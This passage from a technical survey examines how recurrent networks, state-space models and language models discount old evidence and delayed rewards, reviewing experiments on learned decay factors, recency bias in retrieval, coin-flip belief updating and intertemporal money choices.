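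To remember inputs for a long time, a recurrent network needs decay factors close to 1, where a small error can make the weights of old inputs grow instead of shrink. With a factor of 0.999 per step, an input 10,000 steps old has a weight of about 0.00005. If an error changes the factor to 1.001, the weight is about 22,000. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a network typically needed 10 passes through the training data to learn a target whose memory of past inputs faded exponentially, but 1,000 passes when the memory faded as a power of the delay, and the solution it found in the second case was not stable.

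Wang and Li (2023), in *StableSSM*, proved the same limit for state-space models, the family that includes Mamba. Extra layers only multiply the exponential bound by a polynomial. Their remedy is for the network to learn a number λ and use e^λ as the decay rate, rather than learn the rate directly. Because e^λ is always positive, an error in λ can never turn decay into growth. If the rate is 0.001, an error of 0.1 in λ changes it by about 10 per cent. They proved that this makes the approximation stable for linear targets when only the recurrent weights are disturbed. The simplified Mamba-like layer in *On the Importance of Gating* (2026) stores its single decay rate in this form.

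The curse therefore results partly from the choice of parameterization. These theorems also do not imply a single discount factor, because they only require the memory to stay below some exponential curve, and any finite mixture of decaying exponentials does. Proposition 1 requires the weights to follow an exponential curve exactly.

Some of the difficulty remains in any stable network. If each step multiplies the influence of past states by at most ρ, where ρ < 1, then ρ must be close to 1 for the network to forecast a power-law series well. For a memory that falls like t^−1.5, Song's bound implies that reducing the extra error a hundredfold requires −ln ρ to be about ten times smaller, ignoring a logarithmic factor. *Recurrent neural networks* (2024) adds that long memory makes training more sensitive even when the network stays stable, because each parameter affects every update and a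 longer memory keeps more of those effects in the state.

Jiang and colleagues tested several architectures on artificial targets with known memory curves. Recurrent and state-space models were sensitive to how slowly the memory faded, as the theorems predict. Adding layers helped when the output depended on a few scattered inputs, but made results worse when the influence of past inputs faded smoothly.

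### The decay that networks learn

Qin and colleagues trained models of up to about 1.4 billion parameters and measured their decay factors on a text by Shakespeare. In models of 160 million parameters, the median factor in Mamba-2's layers was mostly around 0.8, a half-life of about three tokens. Some layers of two other gated models, GLA and HGRN2, had medians near 0.2. A fourth, LightNet, had almost no decay and predicted text worst. They conclude that medians around 0.8 are best.

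That figure may depend on the factors' starting values, so it should not be read as a natural constant. In the same study, starting a simpler gate's factors higher led to higher factors after training, and the gate did best when they started at 0.99. The figure is also a median, which hides the channels that keep information for a long time.

Other models have learned quite different rates. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) combines attention with exponential decay in an unusual design and reports mean decay factors from 0.915 in the first layer to 0.949 in the last, or half-lives of about 8 and 13 tokens. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), special units started with factors near 0.99, a half-life of about 69 tokens. Training shortened the median half-life of the main group to 1.5 tokens, and none of its 1,536 units kept a factor above 0.97.

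The task matters too. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) examines models copying sequences of 4,096 tokens, a task where forgetting can only hurt. Models with one decay factor per head learned almost no decay, and fixing the factor at 1 left their accuracy unchanged to three decimal places. Models with a factor for each channel kept many channels that erased information quickly, and they copied less accurately. Fixing their factors at 1 without retraining lowered their accuracy further, because the rest of the network relied on the decay.

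Whether gates should depend on the input is less settled. Lin and colleagues changed only the gates in models with 360 million parameters, and gates that depended on the token always predicted better than constant ones. Qin and colleagues found that the range of the decay mattered more than whether it depended on the input. In their largest models with one factor per head, the prediction loss was 2.529 with Mamba-2's gates and 2.552 with factors fixed in advance. Lin and colleagues' comparison isolates the question better, because Qin and colleagues also changed other details of the decay. It suggests that breaking the averaging condition helps, though the gain may be small.

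### Which condition each design breaks

The table applies to varied values, a fixed query, positive weights, and a wait during which new tokens get no weight. Each design divides by the total weight except where noted.

| Design | How an input's weight depends on age | Averaging | Stationarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head, no position information | Not at all (q = 1) | Yes | Yes |
| One head, linear penalty (ALiBi) | Exponentially | Yes | Yes |
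| One head, learned number per distance (T5) | Almost any curve | Yes | No, unless age is ignored |
| One head, rotary encoding | Rises and falls with distance | Yes | No, unless age is ignored |
| Several heads with different slopes | Exponentially within each head | No | Yes |
| Stacked layers with linear penalties | Depends on the other inputs | No | Yes |
| Recurrent, one fixed decay | Exponentially | Yes | Yes |
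| The same without dividing by the total | Exponentially | No, the output is a sum | No, the output shrinks |
| Recurrent, fixed decay per channel | A mixture of exponentials | Yes | No |
| One head with gates that depend on the input | Depends on the tokens in between | No | Yes |

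## How language models weight evidence and delayed rewards

A single attention head can weight its inputs exponentially, but a language model combines many heads and layers, so an experimenter cannot tell from its design how old evidence affects its answers. The experimenter can find out by asking the model for its beliefs and comparing the answers.

### A test that needs only answers

Suppose the experimenter gives a model the engineer's problem. In each prompt, the experimenter lists some of the signals with their ages and asks for the probabilities of the three faults. Each set of signals goes in a new conversation, so no answer can affect the next. This suits Theorem 1 better than questioning a person, who could not easily forget the oil test after reading it.

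The experimenter first presents each signal alone at several ages, to check that the three beliefs are varied enough and do not change with age. The experimenter then presents the signals in pairs and all three together, with every signal the same age. If averaging holds, each pair's belief gives a ratio of weights, and the three ratios are consistent with each other and predict the belief from all three signals. Adding ten hours to every age should then leave these results unchanged.

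In the last step, the experimenter varies the time between two signals, takes the logarithm of the ratio of the newer signal's weight to the older one's, and subtracts the value found when the two were equally old. The subtraction removes the intrinsic weights and leaves the effect of age.

| Weighting rule | Age of the newer signal | Gap of 1 hour | Gap of 2 hours | Gap of 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
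| Halving every hour | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| Halving every hour | 10 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| 1/(1+t) | 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| 1/(1+t) | 10 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

Under exponential weighting, doubling the gap between two signals' ages doubles the logarithm of the ratio of their weights. To test for this, the experimenter has to check that the same gap gives the same log ratio at every age. Checking that the log ratios for ages 0 and 1 and for ages 1 and 2 add up to the log ratio for ages 0 and 2 is not enough, because hyperbolic weights also pass that check (ln 2 + ln 1.5 = ln 3).

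The model's answers must be fairly precise to distinguish the two rules. Suppose the vibration reading is new, the oil test is two hours old, and they have equal intrinsic weights. The halving rule gives fault 1 a probability of 66 per cent, and the hyperbolic rule gives it 62.5 per cent. A model that rounds to the nearest 5 per cent could easily hide this difference. At a gap of four hours, the figures are 76 and 68 per cent, which are easier to distinguish. Averaging over many wordings of the question would help, as would reading the probabilities of the model's possible answers directly where the developer allows it.

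A model that fails the averaging step may still be reasoning well if it multiplies the likelihoods of independent clues. In that case, the experimenter can check whether the log-odds from a single signal shrink by the same proportion every hour, as exponential discounting predicts.

### Stated age and position in the prompt

Older information usually comes earlier in a prompt, so a model that weights recent evidence more heavily may be responding to the stated dates or to the order of the text. Presenting each pair of signals in both orders separates the two effects. Suppose the log ratio in favour of the newer signal is 1.2 when that signal comes last and 0.2 when it comes first. If the two effects simply add, the date contributes 0.7 and coming last contributes 0.5. If the signals are one hour apart, the hourly discount factor for stated age is then about 0.5. An experiment that used only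 chronological order would have given 0.3.

In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models rank 100 passages by relevance to a search query, then rank them again with only invented publication dates added. They dated the lowest-ranked passage 2025 and each passage above it a year earlier, back to 1926. The average date in the top ten became newer by between 0.8 years (Qwen2.5-72B) and 4.8 years (LLaMA3-8B), and one passage moved 95 places. Part of this shift may come from unstable rankings, because the top ten started with the oldest dates and any passage that entered it would have made the average newer.

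A second test used pairs of equally relevant passages and kept their order fixed. Dating the preferred passage 1980 and the other one 2025 reversed up to a quarter of the preferences. Stated dates therefore affect these models' preferences, but the shape of the curve cannot be determined from a single gap of 45 years.

### Forgetting coin flips and die rolls

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) varied the position of evidence without dating it in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They showed models 100 coin flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 75 to 25 per cent halfway, then fitted a discount factor q to the models' answers, using running totals of heads and tails. The best-fitting q ranged from 0.31 for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B to 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. At these values, all past flips together never weigh more than about 1.4 new flips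 for Gemma and 11 for Mistral. Instruction tuning lowered q for Gemma and Llama but raised it for Mistral.

In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) tested two versions each of three small models on rolls of a six-sided die whose favoured face changed halfway through, and on numbers whose mean dropped from 2 to −2. Every fitted discount factor was below 1. The models' departures from the fitted rule typically made up less than 13 per cent of the total error.

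Neither experiment shows that the forgetting is exponential, because both compare exponential forgetting only with perfect memory. Since the truth changed halfway through, hyperbolic weights or a sliding window would probably have beaten perfect memory too.

The two fitted rules also differ in how they treat a pause in the data. The running totals for coin flips would leave the estimate unchanged during an hour without data. Zhang and colleagues raise the whole belief to the power q at each step, which would gradually flatten it if no data arrived. Neither experiment includes a pause, which would help to show which rule describes the models better.

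### When old evidence should count equally

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) used a game to compare 50 people with a wide range of models under 36 conditions. One of four buttons shows red 90 per cent of the time, and the others show red half the time. A player tries buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then guesses which one is biased. Nothing in the game changes over time, so the right discount factor is 1. The researchers fitted a rule that adds up changes in log-belief, with exponential weights that can favour either recent or early rounds. A q above 1 favours early rounds.

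The most successful players had a q close to 1, while many weaker models strongly favoured recent or early evidence. Extended reasoning before answering usually moved q closer to 1. In one game, the accumulated evidence shifted from favouring button C to favouring button A around round 11. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned briefly, it stayed with C, but when it reasoned at length, it switched to A a little late. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the loss in success rate caused by poor use of the evidence by an average of 10.9 percentage points.

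Models can also give more weight to evidence that comes first. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave models balanced evidence on yes-or-no questions and reversed its order. The models stayed closer to their initial beliefs when the supporting evidence came first. Paraphrases of one document were often almost as persuasive as separate documents, which suggests that the models partly count texts instead of independent sources.

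*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) comes closest to the part of the output test that uses singles and pairs. It moved one strong piece of evidence among four positions and also checked whether the effect of a pair could be predicted by adding the separate effects of its members. Because the prediction adds effects, it tests multiplication of likelihoods, not averaging. Models that thought before answering made smaller errors on both checks.

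### What 64 coin tosses are worth

A fixed intrinsic weight is harder to find than a fixed discount factor. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models (8 to 397 billion parameters) the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a full list or as totals of heads and tails. They then added new tosses, usually 16, and measured how far the models' estimates moved. An ideal observer would give the original evidence the weight of 64 new tosses in either form. The models gave it the weight of 20 to 53 new tosses when it was a list, and 9 to 151 when it was a summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

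Forgetting by position could explain why the list was worth less than 64. If it were the only cause and the weights were exponential, q would have to be between about 0.967 and 0.995 per toss. With the values that Gupta and colleagues fitted, the list would be worth fewer than five new tosses. The two studies used partly different models and questions, and the coin in Gupta and colleagues' study actually changed, but a discount factor from one task would still have predicted behavior on the other very poorly.

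Theorem 1 allows a list and a summary to have different weights, since they can count as different signals. It does not allow the weight to depend on how the experimenter asks for the belief, but Li and colleagues found that it did. After a prompt stated the chance of heads, no amount of new evidence moved the estimate under one question. Under another question with the same correct answer, the stated chance counted as much as 54 tosses. In Llama-3.1-8B, a list of 64 tosses strongly affected the prediction of the next toss, while a stated chance hardly did.

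When the models first wrote out the counts, they gave the evidence a weight equal to 58 to 67 tosses in either form. They followed a written count even when it was wrong. Li and colleagues conclude that the models keep an answer but not the evidence behind it, and recalculate its weight by rereading the text.

### Evidence that has expired

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) comes close to testing the effect of a common delay. It gave 12 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, the same documents, question and answer options, and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering, which made every document older by the same amount. The documents' recommendations stopped being valid after a certain date, so the answer should have changed once that date passed. Yet outdated documents led models to give wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly without any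 documents. A model that sticks with the old recommendation satisfies stationarity in a case where it should not.

Corrections are different, because the old version of a corrected fact should have no weight at all. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) kept the correction in a model's retrieved memories but replaced an unrelated statement with an obsolete version of the fact. This made both Qwen models it tested less accurate, and every answer that changed from right to wrong gave the obsolete value. *HoH* (2025) also reports that outdated passages mislead models even when current information is available. A correction should overrule the older statement, as it does in Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi's ranks, but these models seem to mix the two.

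| Experiment | What it tests | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Effect of stated dates | Averaging, common delay, shape of the curve |
| Gupta and colleagues | Forgetting by position | Averaging, common delay, stated dates, rival curves; two outcomes rule out richness |
| Zhang and colleagues | Forgetting by position, with more than two outcomes | Averaging, common delay, stated dates, rival curves |
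| Guiomar and colleagues | Whether early or late evidence counts for more | Averaging, common delay, stated dates, rival curves |
| *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* | Effect of order | Averaging, common delay, stated dates; two outcomes rule out richness |
| *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* | Effect of order; pairs predicted from single items | Averaging, common delay, stated dates |
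| Li and colleagues | Whether evidence has a fixed weight | Common delay, stated dates, effect of age; two outcomes rule out richness |
| *Stale-Document Poisoning* | Change in the present date | Averaging, richness, shape of the curve |
| *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* and *HoH* | Whether outdated items keep their influence | Averaging, common delay, shape of the curve |

### Sooner and later rewards

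*Utility Engineering* (2025) compared how well hyperbolic and exponential curves describe the way language models discount future rewards. It had models choose between $1,000 now and amounts from $500 to $30,000 after delays of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, it estimated the amount that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's results closely, and an exponential curve fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic curve generally fitted more capable models better than less capable ones, and the exponential curve fitted them worse. These results exclude models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve.

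The fits assume that the value of money is proportional to its amount, and the conclusion depends on this assumption. Suppose a model's choices show no preference between $1,000 now and either $2,200 in 12 months or $3,400 in 24 months. Hyperbolic weights with k = 0.1 per month would explain this. So would exponential weights, if the model's utility rose by the same factor from $1,000 to $2,200 as from $2,200 to $3,400. Such a utility function would be strange, but choices that all involve $1,000 now cannot rule it out.

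Delaying both options would show whether the language model's preferences are stationary. If they are, it must value $1,000 in 12 months and $2,200 in 24 months equally, whatever its utility function. Under the hyperbolic model, only about $1,545 in 24 months would match the $1,000. A fuller test would also change the current date given in the prompt, much as Halevy returned to the students four weeks later.

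*EconEvals* (2025) summarises similar choices differently, by their implied interest rate. It asks a model to choose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a later amount, with delays of one month, six months, one year and five years. Exponential discounting would give the same rate at every delay. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.5 per year would give a rate of about 41 per cent at one year and 25 per cent at five.

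In some models neither curve describes the choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied amounts and delays under a single neutral instruction. In most of the models it tested, including several reasoning models, the chance of choosing the later payment did not rise with the reward and fall with the delay as any normal discounting rule requires.

Estimates of models' patience have also changed. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted hyperbolic curves and found every model it tested more impatient than people. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found their models more patient than people. Using a standard questionnaire of 27 choices, they estimated the discount rate k at below 0.005 for the models and about 0.013 for people. If k is per day, as is usual for this questionnaire, $100 in 100 days would be worth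 at least $67 now to the models and about $43 to people. The results may differ because of newer models, different questions, or both.

### Stability under rewording

*Utility Engineering* provides the best evidence of stability. It translated preference questions into seven languages, changed their spelling, phrasing and option labels, and placed them in long software logs. The utilities it estimated for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. But these were utilities for outcomes such as receiving a kayak, and the paper did not repeat the tests for the discount curves.

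The evidence on delayed rewards is less reassuring. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. Without a deadline, the model preferred the same option whichever was listed first. With a deadline between one and five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, yet the model chose the larger sum in about half the cases, mostly because of the order of the options. Of the 30 models compared, only some of the strongest, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose sensibly at least 95 per cent of the time. Step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model more impatient about immediate rewards and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

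### Rule, prompt or imitation?

These answers may therefore reflect how a model reads a prompt, or what people have written about money and patience, rather than a weighting rule of its own. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-Reasoner chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future, which supports the first explanation. The models that reasoned correctly about time also adopted a future orientation when they chose for themselves as AI systems. A discount rate estimated from one such prompt may describe the role in the prompt more than the model.

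Imitation could explain the models' hyperbolic curves, since people also tend to discount hyperbolically and have written a great deal about it. But it does not easily explain why one study found models much more impatient than people and another found them much more patient. Models also do not simply copy how people use evidence. In the button game, poor use of the evidence lowered the success rate of models with extended reasoning by 2.9 percentage points and that of people by 5.8. Centaur, a family of models fine-tuned on human behavioural data, performed near chance, and its fitted memory was far from people's.

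Some evidence also points to an internal preference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found activity inside Qwen3-4B that tracks its choice between the short and long term. Adding a fixed pattern to that activity multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. The model's internal state therefore affects its patience, though a prompt might set that state differently each time. In the coin experiment, Li and colleagues used this kind of intervention to give two 8-billion-parameter models a new belief, and 16 more tosses undid it.

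The objection looks largely right about delayed rewards, because the best-fitting curve comes from one kind of question and nobody has shown that it still fits when the questions are reworded. The objection is weaker for evidence, because reasoning models move towards the correct weights, which don't depend on the wording. Even then, the weights seem to come more from calculations the models write out than from a fixed rule. An experimenter could test for a rule by fitting q on half of the wordings and predicting the model's answers to the other half, preferably using unfamiliar goods and odd delays that are unlikely to appear in textbooks.
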